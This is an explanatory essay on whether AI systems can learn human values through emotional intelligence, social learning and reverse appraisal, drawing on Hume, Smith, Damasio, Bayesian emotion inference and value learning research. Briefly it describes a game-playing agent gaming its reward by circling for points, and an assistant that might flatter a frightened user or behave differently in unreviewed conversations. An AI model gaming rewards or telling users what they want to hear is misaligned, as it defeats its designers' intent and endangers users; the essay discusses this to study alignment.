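# Whether AI systems can learn human values through emotional intelligence and social learning

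## What it means for a machine to learn human values

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to learn what people care about from evidence about people, rather than from rules a programmer writes in advance. The evidence might be choices, text, ratings of a machine's answers, facial expressions or the habits of a community. Value learning belongs to AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values.

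Much of the appeal of having machines learn human values is that nobody has produced a set of moral rules complete and precise enough to program. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) thinks that extracting standards from examples of human conduct would only partly solve this problem. Someone still has to choose whose conduct the machine learns from, and the record of what people do includes their mistakes.

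Children learn values from experience rather than from a finished list. They feel things, watch faces, copy adults, and are praised and scolded, and after some years most of them care about fairness, honesty, or a younger brother. Could a machine learn values the same way? Microsoft's *Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence*, a research post from around 2019, hypothesized that emotional intelligence is the key to machines that are "aligned with the values of humanity". Whether that is plausible depends on what one means by "values", "emotional intelligence" and especially "learn".

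### Value, preference, desire and welfare

A man with chest pains describes them to an AI assistant and asks whether he should worry. He smiles if the assistant reassures him and gets upset if it warns him.

His desire, preference, values and welfare are four different things. His momentary desire is to hear that nothing is wrong. His preference is a ranking of options. If he could read two draft answers side by side, he would pick the soothing one. His values are the things he cares about and would stand by on reflection, such as being there while his daughter grows up. His welfare is what is in fact good for him, which depends on the state of his heart, whatever he wants this evening. His values can also conflict with his welfare. If he refuses to go to hospital because he will not leave his sick wife alone, he acts on something he values at some risk to his welfare.

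Preferences are an imperfect stand-in for people's interests and values, though an appealing one because they can be observed in behavior. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect what they value. Gabriel adds that people prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply, and that some preferences are malicious. He also notes that people who have had little all their lives may come to want little, so a machine that served only their preferences would perpetuate their deprivation.

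Preferences are still useful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of these but a poor target in its own right. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes preferences from values, noting that a preference also depends on what the person currently believes about the options. If the man learns that his symptoms fit a heart attack, he may come to prefer the alarming answer even though his values haven't changed.

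Researchers often skip these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, scored 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Their sample probably skews the result somewhat, because they gathered papers that cite four well-known works, and those four are largely about training models on human feedback, which uses preferences as data. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers drawn from a keyword search of a publications database, and they also complain that definitions are diverse and often shallow. This matters in practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that training on human feedback gives every rating the same weight, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing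 taste.

### Reading feelings and caring about them

In psychology, emotional intelligence is a set of skills, not a kind of kindness. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, divide it into four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them to help thought, understanding them, and managing them in oneself and in others. Suppose the man with chest pains rings a friend. She hears the fear under his joking tone (perceiving). She lets her own unease draw her attention to the possibility that the pains are serious (using). She knows that a frightened man may turn angry if she pushes too hard (understanding), so she calms him just enough that he agrees to go to hospital (managing).

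The four areas of problem-solving may not be four separate mental abilities. Mayer and colleagues concede that scores on the standard test reflect between one and three underlying abilities, and that there is no good evidence for a distinct ability to use emotions.

Managing emotions includes steering other people's feelings towards "a desired outcome", but the definition leaves open who desires it, and this gap is important for the question of values. *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes*, a study of how people regulate one another's feelings, describes the same ability as managing emotions "to achieve personal goals". The skills are also only weakly linked to a pleasant character. Mayer and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.25 between emotional intelligence and agreeableness, so each accounts for about six per cent of the variation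 in the other.

A skilled con artist illustrates that gap. He meets a widow, notices within minutes that she is lonely, works out what she longs to hear, and says it at the right moment in the right tone. He is gifted in the four abilities, but he has only one of the three parts of what people call "empathy". Cognitive empathy is working out correctly what another person feels or wants, and he has plenty of it. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another's feeling, so that their distress is bad for oneself. He lacks this, so the widow's ruin will not trouble him. He also lacks concern, which is the motivation to promote another's good. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) finds a similar three-way split across the research literature, under the names cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy.

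Affective empathy and concern can also occur without each other. The entry *Empathy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people so overwhelmed by another's suffering that they can attend only to their own discomfort, a state psychologists call personal distress. Such a person may simply leave the room. Conversely, recognizing that someone is in need may be enough for concern, without any shared feeling. This leaves open the possibility that a machine could care about people, in the sense of reliably working for their good, without feeling anything.

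The con artist is an illustration, not a clinical finding, and cognitive and affective empathy seldom separate as cleanly in real people as in their definitions. A common theory holds that psychopathic people have normal cognitive empathy and lack only affective empathy. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes an early version of this theory, the "emotion paradox", in which people understand emotional information but do not let it guide what they do. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that found significant deficits in both kinds of empathy, slightly larger for the affective kind.

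*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) compares language models to people with psychopathy, but considers the comparison limited because psychopathy involves blunted emotional machinery and a language model has none. That claim is about feeling. Experiments can address the separate question of whether some internal state in a model serves some of the functions that feeling serves in people.

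Language models already do well on the skills alone, though unevenly. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) cites Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro's finding that leading models outscored humans on five tests of emotional intelligence, but it also cites an earlier benchmark on which models fell well short of people. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), Lv, Chen and colleagues gave nine models 480 items based on the four-ability framework. Every model had trouble with feelings that a speaker hides, and none got more than about 38 per cent of those items right in English. In one scenario, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without giving specifics, and the junior asks whether the senior has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the junior's feeling as grievance, but the correct answer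 was restrained dislike.

### Learning from other people

Social learning is learning from others rather than alone by trial and error. A girl who sees her brother burn his hand on the stove learns not to touch it. She imitates, holding her fork the way her father does. Adults teach her in words, sometimes with reasons, and they praise her for sharing and scold her for hitting. Well before she can follow an explanation, she uses other people's emotions as information. A toddler who meets a strange dog looks at her mother's face before deciding whether to be afraid.

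Each of these has a rough counterpart in machine learning. Developers can train a system to imitate human demonstrations, give it written principles, or score its behaviour, much as adults praise and blame a child. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain people's behaviour, resembles a child learning by watching. The counterparts are only rough because children already have feelings that help them learn. A scolding works partly because disapproval already hurts. A machine has only what its designers build in and what its training produces, and there is no guarantee that this includes anything like minding disapproval.

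Gabriel adds that a child or machine learning virtue by example needs a virtuous person to learn from. Someone has to decide who is virtuous, and observing more people does not settle that question.

### Reward, policy and how a language model learns

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a machine by something like praise and blame. The system takes an action in some situation, and a program returns a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then makes actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The result is a policy π, a rule that assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each situation s. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

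The designers choose a number that they hope tracks what they have in mind, but nothing in this procedure refers to their intention itself. The number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something they cannot measure directly. Gabriel describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, piling up points, and never finished the race.

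A language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, learns in two main stages. In the first, developers train it on vast amounts of human writing to predict how each passage continues, adjusting its internal settings when it is wrong. Predicting what follows when a man in a story clutches his chest, for example, is easier for a model that has learned about hearts, fear, wives and doctors. The model therefore learns a great deal about what people value. This does not ensure that it will act on those values, because it also learns to continue the writing of cruel and careless people. Smart and colleagues note that success at prediction does not mean that a model is safe to use.

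Training on feedback comes next. People, and increasingly other AI models, judge the model's answers, commonly by choosing the better of two. In the classic version, a separate program called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. The resulting assistant has a recognisable manner. It is usually helpful and polite, and it tends to suggest seeing a doctor when asked about health.

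### Predicting, acting and having a motive

Suppose such an assistant kindly and clearly tells the man to get his chest pains checked now. Whether it has learned human values depends on which of at least three achievements we mean by "learn".

The assistant may be able to predict what people value. When asked what most people in the man's position would want on reflection, it answers that they would want the truth. An examination can establish that the assistant has this ability, but the con artist would pass the same examination. A model can get a long way towards this ability through text prediction alone.

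A machine may also act on what people value in conditions like those it met in training. This takes more than prediction, as tests by Lv and colleagues suggest. GPT-5 identified and reasoned about emotions more accurately than Kimi K2 (about 54 per cent against 47 in English). Yet when judges compared the two models' emotional conversations, GPT-5 won fewer than 2 per cent of the comparisons that were not draws. Both are 2025 models with newer successors, so the scores are dated. GPT-5 did poorly partly because it would acknowledge a feeling briefly and then list solutions. That is a poor reply to a wife whose husband forgot their anniversary, but it might be closer to the right one for a man with chest pains. Judging replies by which one people like better will not always reward the right one.

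Or the assistant may have the value as a motive that continues to guide it in new conditions. "Motive" here means a stable tendency to work towards the man's good that does not depend on the particular cues, rewards or supervision present in training, and it implies no feeling. This is usually what people hope for when they talk of machines with human values. Good conduct in familiar conditions is weak evidence of it, because many different motives produce the same conduct. An assistant might recommend a doctor because that serves the man, or because raters liked answers that mention doctors, and in ordinary use nobody can tell which. Smart and colleagues report an argument by Arvan that this makes alignment provably impossible, since any finite record of good behaviour fits endlessly many ways of behaving badly later. If that argument ruled out alignment, it would also rule out learning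 the laws of physics, which finite data underdetermine too. But it does explain why more of the same testing helps so little.

Changing the conditions so that rival motives predict different behaviour helps observers tell the motives apart. The psychologist Daniel Batson did this with people in experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His subjects watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson raised some subjects' sympathy, for instance by asking them to imagine how the other person felt, and varied how easily subjects could get out of helping. If sympathetic people help only to end their own discomfort, they should leave when leaving is easy, but the sympathetic subjects tended to stay and help. Critics replied that they may have wanted to spare themselves bad memories, or that sympathy blurs the distinction between self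 and other, and Batson has not excluded every selfish explanation. Still, observers learned more about motive from one change in the conditions than they would have from any number of repetitions of the original scene.

The same kind of test works for the assistant. The man might plead with it to say that he is fine, threaten to switch to a friendlier product, or describe his symptoms in a way that no training example resembled, late in a long conversation that no one will review. An assistant that only predicts his values could still tell him what he wants to hear, and one that merely acts well in familiar conditions might or might not continue to do so. Motive without knowledge wouldn't help him either, because a devoted friend who knows nothing about hearts may tell him to lie down and rest. We should therefore ask whether any proposal to teach machines values, through feelings or through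 other people, produces accurate prediction, good conduct in familiar conditions, or a motive that holds when the conditions change.

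## Do emotions carry our values?

The case for teaching machines values through feelings rests on a short argument:

1. In people, emotions encode values, or at least reveal them.
2. An outside system can observe or model those emotions.
3. So a system with access to people's emotions has access to their values.

If the first premise is false and emotions don't carry our values, AI systems won't learn those values by reading faces more accurately. The strong version of the premise is that emotions encode our values, so a complete record of a person's emotions would contain everything she cares about. A weaker version is that emotions are only evidence of what we value and can be misleading.

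### Moral feeling in Hume and Smith

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views that give emotions and desires the leading role in morality. In Book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume argues that moral convictions move people to act but reason alone does not, so moral convictions cannot come from reason alone. A man may work out by reasoning that the village well is poisoned, but he will do nothing about it unless he cares whether anyone lives.

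Hume illustrates this with an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a taller tree and kills its parent. A son who murders his father stands in the same relation to him as the young tree does to the oak, yet nobody thinks the tree wicked. If people detected wickedness by tracing relations between things, they would find it in both cases. Only the murder arouses a feeling of blame, and we find that feeling by looking into ourselves. One could object that the son chose to kill. Hume answers that a choice is just a different cause of the same relation, but this is rather hasty, since most people think the choice is what makes the killing murder.

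Philosophers also dispute the claim that reason alone doesn't move people to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) describes John McDowell's view that seeing a reason to act can explain why a virtuous person acts, with no separate desire needed.

Hume and his friend Adam Smith traced moral feeling to sympathy, by which they meant sharing another person's feelings. Hume thought feelings spread between people like a contagion. A spectator at an operation feels pity and terror before the surgeon begins, just from seeing the assistants lay out bandages and heat the irons. Smith thought we sympathise by imagining ourselves in another person's place, and that we approve of their reaction if it roughly matches what we then feel. When a neighbour rages for a week over a scratched car door, we imagine ourselves in his place and feel nowhere near as angry, so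 we think he is overreacting.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has revived the idea that moral judgement begins with feeling. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. People immediately condemn them and then mention birth defects, which the story has already ruled out. Haidt concludes that people mostly use moral reasoning to defend judgements they have already made by gut reaction. But his subjects may have sensed a good reason they could not put into words, such as the risk that the siblings would suffer for it later. The philosopher Joshua May adds that unrelated emotions, like disgust at a bad smell, shift moral judgements only slightly.

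The encyclopedia's reply to May is that the sentimentalists' case never depended on stray emotions. Their main evidence is that people condemn much the same things that anger or distress them anyway, which would be an odd coincidence if feeling played no part. I find this overlap persuasive evidence that feelings help shape our values, but weaker evidence that people feel something every time they act on one.

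### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes such patients as having average intelligence and memory but making choices against their own long-term interests. Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that experience attaches bodily feelings to situations, and that these feelings return in similar situations and steer our choices. *Unconscious knowledge* treats this as the scientific version of "gut feeling".

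The main test is a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card in decks A and B pays $100, but every ten cards also carry $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. Each card in decks C and D pays only $50, but every ten cards carry just $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. The experimenters also measured how much the players sweated. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients reacted to wins and losses after they happened but did not develop the anticipatory response that would have distinguished the bad decks.

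*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists the main criticisms of this evidence: players may simply work out which decks pay, the emotion may follow the choice instead of guiding it, and healthy players vary a good deal in their strategies. Another possible explanation for the patients' poor results is trouble changing their minds rather than a lack of gut feelings. The first eight cards of deck B all pay $100 without a loss, so a player learns to like the deck and then has to unlearn that preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the big losses came early, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people.

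Defenders reply that the hypothesis also rests on other kinds of data, and that Damasio never claimed feelings replace reasoning. Even if they are right, the patients presumably still wanted to win money while they were losing it. This suggests that emotion helps people act on what they care about, but it does not show that their values are stored in emotion.

### Emotions as a running estimate

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact way to say what an emotion might do. A value function is a running estimate of how well things are going, measured by the reward that is still to come. The value of a situation s is the total reward a system can expect from there if it keeps to its policy:

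V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over what might happen, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system improves each estimate by comparing it with the next. When it moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, it adds α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] to V(s), where α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a woman walks home from her office every night along Station Road and through an underpass, and one night someone robs her in the underpass. Every estimate starts at 0, the robbery scores −10, α is one half and there is no discounting. The estimate for the underpass falls to −5. The next night, when she walks from Station Road into the underpass, the estimate for Station Road falls to −2.5, although nothing bad has ever happened there. The night after that, the estimate for the office falls to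 −1.25. Real fear spreads similarly, from the place of an attack to whatever leads there.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared emotions to a value function in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He had read about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Asked what corresponds to emotion in machine learning, Sutskever said "some kind of a value function thing", though he doubted there was a great analogy. He explained that much current training scores only the finished solution, so a system may take thousands of steps before it learns anything. A value function gives an earlier signal, just as a chess player who loses a piece can see that something has gone wrong well before checkmate.

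Sutskever told the story from memory and was unsure whether the cause was a stroke or an accident, so it adds little to Damasio's evidence. More interestingly, he suggests that human emotions work in so many settings because they are simple, even if hunger now misleads people who are surrounded by food. He also thinks a system without a value function can do anything it could do with one, only more slowly. On that view, emotions would help a learner reach its goals faster, but the goals would have to come from somewhere else.

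Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, makes the stronger claim that values themselves have this form. Animals can't observe their lifetime success at leaving descendants, so they evolved to find things that tended to go with it rewarding, such as food, safety and company. The brain then forms concepts that group together situations in which rewards came, and attaches good or bad affect to those concepts. Sotala defines human values as these concepts with their attached affect, which encodes at least part of the brain's value function. For example, a child who is warm, fed and safe among her family comes to feel good about the idea of family, and may keep valuing it for its own sake long after her family stops providing these things.

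Sotala's proposal has some advantages over a bare list of preferences. American law once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land, which became a problem when aeroplanes arrived. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that had learned only that owners preferred unlimited rights could not have worked out that most would lose little by the change, but one that had learned what they liked about owning land might have. Affect also changes with circumstances, as a value function should. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but when deprived of salt they come to like it, and they start wanting it before they have tasted it in that state.

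But "value" now has two meanings. A value function estimates future reward, which is whatever the brain happens to reinforce, and nothing in the theory guarantees that this matches the values a person would stand by on reflection. Sotala also concedes that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it would not have predicted the known finding that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

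### Moral learning without shared distress

If children acquire moral values partly by sharing other people's distress, children who do not share it should have trouble learning those values. The psychologist James Blair proposed a similar explanation of psychopathy. In his account, a crying face normally curbs a child's aggression, and the child comes to feel bad about whatever caused the crying. A child who is not troubled by crying would not learn to feel bad about what caused it.

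Blair tested this in 1995 with a distinction that most children draw very young. Hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking in class would be fine with her permission. He asked ten psychopathic and ten other inmates of secure hospitals similar questions. The psychopathic inmates did not draw the distinction, and they were less likely than the others to say that an act was wrong because it hurt someone.

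But the psychopaths said that hitting and talking in class were both wrong even if the teacher allowed them, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as lightly as talking. He suspected that they wanted to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive by telling 109 offenders that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong even without a rule against them, and asking which ones. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, although some components of the score did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small links between psychopathy and moral judgement.

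Philosophers have relied heavily on the older finding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaun Nichols holds that people treat a rule as moral when it forbids something that already upsets them. He cites psychopathic people as evidence. Heidi Maibom and May respond that faulty reasoning explains psychopathic judgement better than missing emotion does. Psychopathic people also have some difficulty working out what others feel, so they are not a clean test of either view.

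The newer evidence suggests that someone unmoved by others' pain can still learn fairly well what people consider wrong, but sorting tasks cannot show whether that person minds doing wrong. The research therefore gives little support to the idea that affective empathy is necessary for moral knowledge, and largely leaves open whether it is necessary for moral motivation.

### Where feeling and value come apart

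An addict craves a drug and wishes he did not. Sotala draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, so an animal or person can want something intensely without liking it much. Sotala therefore looks for values mainly in liking, which he admits is a conjecture. He can model the wish to quit as bad affect around the idea of being a drug user, but he grants that his framework does not fully explain why the addict still takes the drug. Sutskever also names addiction as an exception to his claim that the human value function is very robust.

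What a person likes does not always reveal her values. A vegetarian may want and like bacon but refuse it because of how farmers keep pigs. Sotala could reply that the thought of eating a pig feels bad to her even though the taste feels good, which is probably true of many vegetarians. But the strengths of these two feelings do not settle which one expresses her values, and when she is hungry the pleasure may be much stronger. Her refusal expresses her values because she stands by it when she thinks it over, and a measurement of how good or bad she feels leaves that out.

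Duty is a separate problem for the first premise. Suppose a man visits his father in a care home every Sunday, though he finds the visits dull, has never much liked his father, and drives home in a bad mood. A defender of the premise can say that the man would feel guilty if he stopped. Perhaps he would, but he never stops, so he never feels the guilt. Anyone who recorded his emotions for ten years would find boredom and irritation, and might conclude that he should stay at home. Nichols's theory allows for such cases, because a person can apply a moral rule without feeling anything at the time, even if feeling explains why the rule took hold.

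In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom objects to relying on shared feeling, even when it is warm and sincere. He argues that empathy works like a spotlight, falling on one person at a time, usually someone nearby, appealing or similar to ourselves, and that it doesn't respond to how many people are affected. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a gravely ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment. Most subjects asked to imagine her feelings moved her up the list, ahead of children who had a stronger claim but whose feelings nobody had described. Most of those told to stay objective left her where she was.

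Bloom's argument is narrower than his title suggests. He recommends compassion guided by reasoning about consequences, and compassion is a form of concern, which most people would count as an emotion. His argument shows that a system that weighted people's interests by the strength of the feelings they arouse would favour whoever was in view, but it does not show that values are unrelated to emotion.

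### Correcting feelings with other feelings

The sentimentalist David Hume raises this bias as an objection to his own theory in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, yet we esteem the same virtues in China as in England, so esteem seems not to come from sympathy. He answers that people who judged only from their own position would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed, so they learn to judge from a shared point of view. A master may feel more warmly towards a diligent servant than towards Brutus, the Roman patriot he has read about, but he does not rank the servant higher, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if he were as close to him.

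Hume thinks that what people call reason in such cases is a "general calm determination of the passions". Smith agrees that one feeling corrects another. He observes that a man who is to lose his little finger tomorrow will not sleep tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save his finger. Smith thinks kindly feeling towards them is too weak to explain this. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he argues that the man imagines how he would look to an impartial spectator and is moved by "a stronger love, a more powerful affection", the love of what is honourable and noble.

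The addict's shame, the vegetarian's horror at the slaughterhouse and the Sunday visitor's wish to be a decent son all fit this account well. The theory risks becoming true by definition, since a sentimentalist can call anything that overrides a feeling a calm feeling. But people who cared about nothing would plausibly see no point in correcting themselves.

This reply weakens the argument about machines. Reflection draws on facts, arguments and conversations with other people, so a reading of someone's current emotions leaves out much of what shapes her values. Hume also admits that the correction sometimes changes only our language, while the feelings stay "stubborn and inalterable". In those cases, a person's words are a better guide to her values than her feelings.

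Emotions are at least evidence of what people value, and ordinary people use them that way. *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates* describes a study in which most participants distrusted a person's professed values when the matching feelings were missing, though the answers were far from unanimous. Fear and grief can also show what someone cares about when she has never put it into words. But to infer a value from a feeling, a system would need to know what the feeling is about, whether the person endorses it, and what she would feel after learning more and thinking it over. For example, a system that relied only on a vegetarian's longing look at bacon would order it for her, even though she has chosen not to eat meat. A machine with affect of its own, of the kind surveyed in *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), would need the same information about its own feelings.

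## Inferring what people value from the emotions they show

An airline cancels a flight. One passenger is furious because she will miss her sister's wedding, and another is relieved because he was dreading the meeting he was flying to. Anyone who knows about the cancellation and sees their faces can guess something about what each passenger wanted.

Appraisal theories in psychology explain why we can infer what people value from the emotions they show. According to these theories, emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event against her own goals and expectations. The theories differ on the exact criteria, but these usually include whether the event helps or hinders what she wants, whether she expected it, who caused it, and whether she could have changed it.

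People's expectations make it harder to infer what they value from their emotions. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes an experiment in which people judged how a gambler felt after a bet. Their judgements depended on how much he won and how that compared with the bet's average payout, and they thought he would feel worse if he had narrowly missed a bigger prize. So if a man looks glum after winning $20 because he was hoping for $100, an observer who ignores his hopes might conclude that he dislikes money.

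### Working backwards from a smile

Appraisal theory runs from wants and expectations to emotions. Reverse appraisal is the same reasoning run backwards, from the event and the emotion to what the person wanted or expected. Ong and colleagues express it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With a value in place of their beliefs and desires, it reads:

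P(value | emotion, event) ∝ P(emotion | value, event) × P(value)

The observer lists the things the person might care about. For each one, he multiplies how likely he thought the person was to care about it before seeing the emotion by how likely the person would be to show that emotion if they did. He then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a woman unwraps a teapot, and the odds that she wanted one are even. Suppose also that people smile at gifts they want 80 per cent of the time and at gifts they don't want 5 per cent of the time. She smiles. The probability that she wanted the teapot is now

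(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.425 ≈ 94 per cent.

But her family has good manners, and its members smile at 40 per cent of the gifts they don't want. Then the same smile yields only

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67 per cent.

She smiles at wanted gifts as often as before, but she now smiles more often at unwanted ones, so her smile is weaker evidence that she wanted the gift. She used to be sixteen times as likely to smile at a wanted gift as at an unwanted one, and now she is only twice as likely. If she smiled equally often at every gift, her smiles would be no evidence of what she wanted, however many the observer saw.

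A machine that doesn't account for manners will misjudge some people with high confidence. Suppose it watches a hundred members of polite families open presents, and fifty of them wanted what they got. Forty of those fifty smile, and so do twenty of the others. The machine still assumes that only 5 per cent of people who didn't want their present will smile, so it calculates a 94 per cent chance that each of the sixty people who smiled wanted theirs, and it is wrong about twenty of them. It may detect that people smile more than it predicted, but it could attribute that to well-chosen presents. To discover its mistake, it would need other evidence, such as which presents people later give away.

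The observer's prior knowledge also matters. If the woman had asked for a teapot and the probability that she wanted it was 90 per cent, even a polite smile would raise it to 95 per cent. If this was her third teapot in three years and the probability was 10 per cent, the same smile would raise it only to 18 per cent.

So far the calculation concerns what she wanted, which may differ from what she values. A smoker who is trying to quit may beam when someone gives her a carton of cigarettes. Her smile is good evidence that she wants them. But if smokers who wish to quit smile at cigarettes as often as smokers who don't, the smile does not help an observer learn whether she would stand by her smoking on reflection. A look of shame as she puts the carton in her bag would help a good deal, because a smoker who is content to smoke has little reason to feel ashamed.

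What an emotion is about often reveals more about a person's values than the emotion itself. Ong and colleagues point out that "John is angry" leaves out whether he is angry about a bad result or about the unfair process that led to it. If John loses a promotion, anger at the result suggests he wanted the job, while anger at the process suggests he cares about fairness. A system that only labels his face "angry" cannot distinguish these cases. Ong and colleagues thought representing such differences well might be the largest hurdle for models of this kind.

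### Grace, John and the white powder

*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason backwards in this way. In its fictional scenario, a woman called Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. She either wants John to live or wants him dead, and believes either that he was on the plane or that he took a safe one. Then she learns whether he is alive. The experimenters made a photograph of her reaction for each of the eight combinations of desire, belief and outcome, blending expressions such as happiness and surprise. Participants rated how plausible each pair of desire and belief was.

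Participants who saw only Grace's reaction to the final news could tell what she wanted but mostly could not tell what she had believed. Another group, who also saw her face as she anticipated the outcome, could tell both. If she looked happy and then sad, they concluded that she had wrongly expected to get her wish. Desires seem easier to infer than beliefs from an early age. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, found that children of about five could work out what a character wanted from an expression that stayed the same throughout, but could not consistently work out what she believed.

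To test whether the adults were following Bayes' rule, Wu and colleagues asked separate groups how likely each of Grace's mental states was beforehand and how well each face fitted each state. They multiplied these ratings together and compared the results with the main group's inferences. The correlation was at least 0.95 in every experiment, but fell to between about 0.09 and 0.53 when they left Grace's face out of the calculation. They also trained a program to link features such as a smile directly to mental states, without reasoning about causes. On new cases, its correlation with people's answers was typically 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model. This is some evidence that a list of what each expression usually means is a poor substitute for understanding why people react as they do.

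In another version, Grace finds white powder and puts it in John's coffee. She either believes it is poison or believes it is sugar. Some of the photographs showed how Grace would react if she wanted John to live but thought the powder was poison. Participants saw that she wanted him to live, and wrongly concluded that she thought the powder was sugar, because they assumed that people act sensibly on their desires.

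That assumption is usually good, and it helped participants when Grace's action did fit her state of mind. But Wu and colleagues warn that it can mislead in cases of coercion, addiction and compulsion. An observer who applied it rigidly might see a smoker look miserable as she lights a cigarette and conclude that she doesn't know cigarettes are bad for her.

The experiments show that people's inferences are coherent, but not that they are accurate. Grace is fictional, so the correct answer was whatever the experimenters had in mind when they made her face. Participants also had only two possible desires to choose from, whereas an observer of a real person has to think of the possibilities first.

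### Guilt on a game show

Money, fairness and reputation all matter to contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. A player who wanted only money would always steal, but real players split about half the time.

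Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, used this game to model how observers predict emotions. Their model works in three steps:

1. From a player's choice, it infers how much he cares about money, how much he dislikes getting more than the other player, and how much he dislikes getting less. It also infers how much he wants the audience to think well of him on each count, and what he expected the other player to do.
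2. It works out how the result compares with what he wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
3. It turns those comparisons into predictions of 20 emotions, using links that it has learned from observers' answers.

If Arthur splits and Bella steals, observers expect Arthur to feel disappointment, envy and contempt. The model could match observers' predictions across the 20 emotions only if it considered more than money. Preferences about fairness and reputation affected the predictions for nearly every emotion. To capture guilt, the model had to consider what had happened to a player and also infer why he had acted as he did.

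The model predicts emotions from values, but its structure suggests which emotions would be useful for inferring values. If Bella looks guilty after taking the whole pot, she probably cares about something besides money. Arthur's disappointment is harder to interpret because he may mind losing the money, coming off worse than Bella, or looking foolish on television. Changing the conditions would help, as it did in Batson's experiments on sympathy. If Arthur is as upset about losing a pot of $5 as he would be about losing $50,000, money is probably not his main concern.

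Houlihan and colleagues compared their model with observers' predictions and did not test either against what players really felt. They acknowledge that people predict others' emotions well in some situations and make systematic errors in others. An earlier study that they cite did use emotions reported by the people involved. A simple program received people's ratings of 25 aspects of an event and had to pick which of 14 emotions the person involved had reported. It was right for 51 per cent of 6,000 real events, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Knowing how an event bears on someone therefore tells an observer a lot about that person's feelings, but it was often not enough for this program to identify the emotion.

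### How much a face reveals

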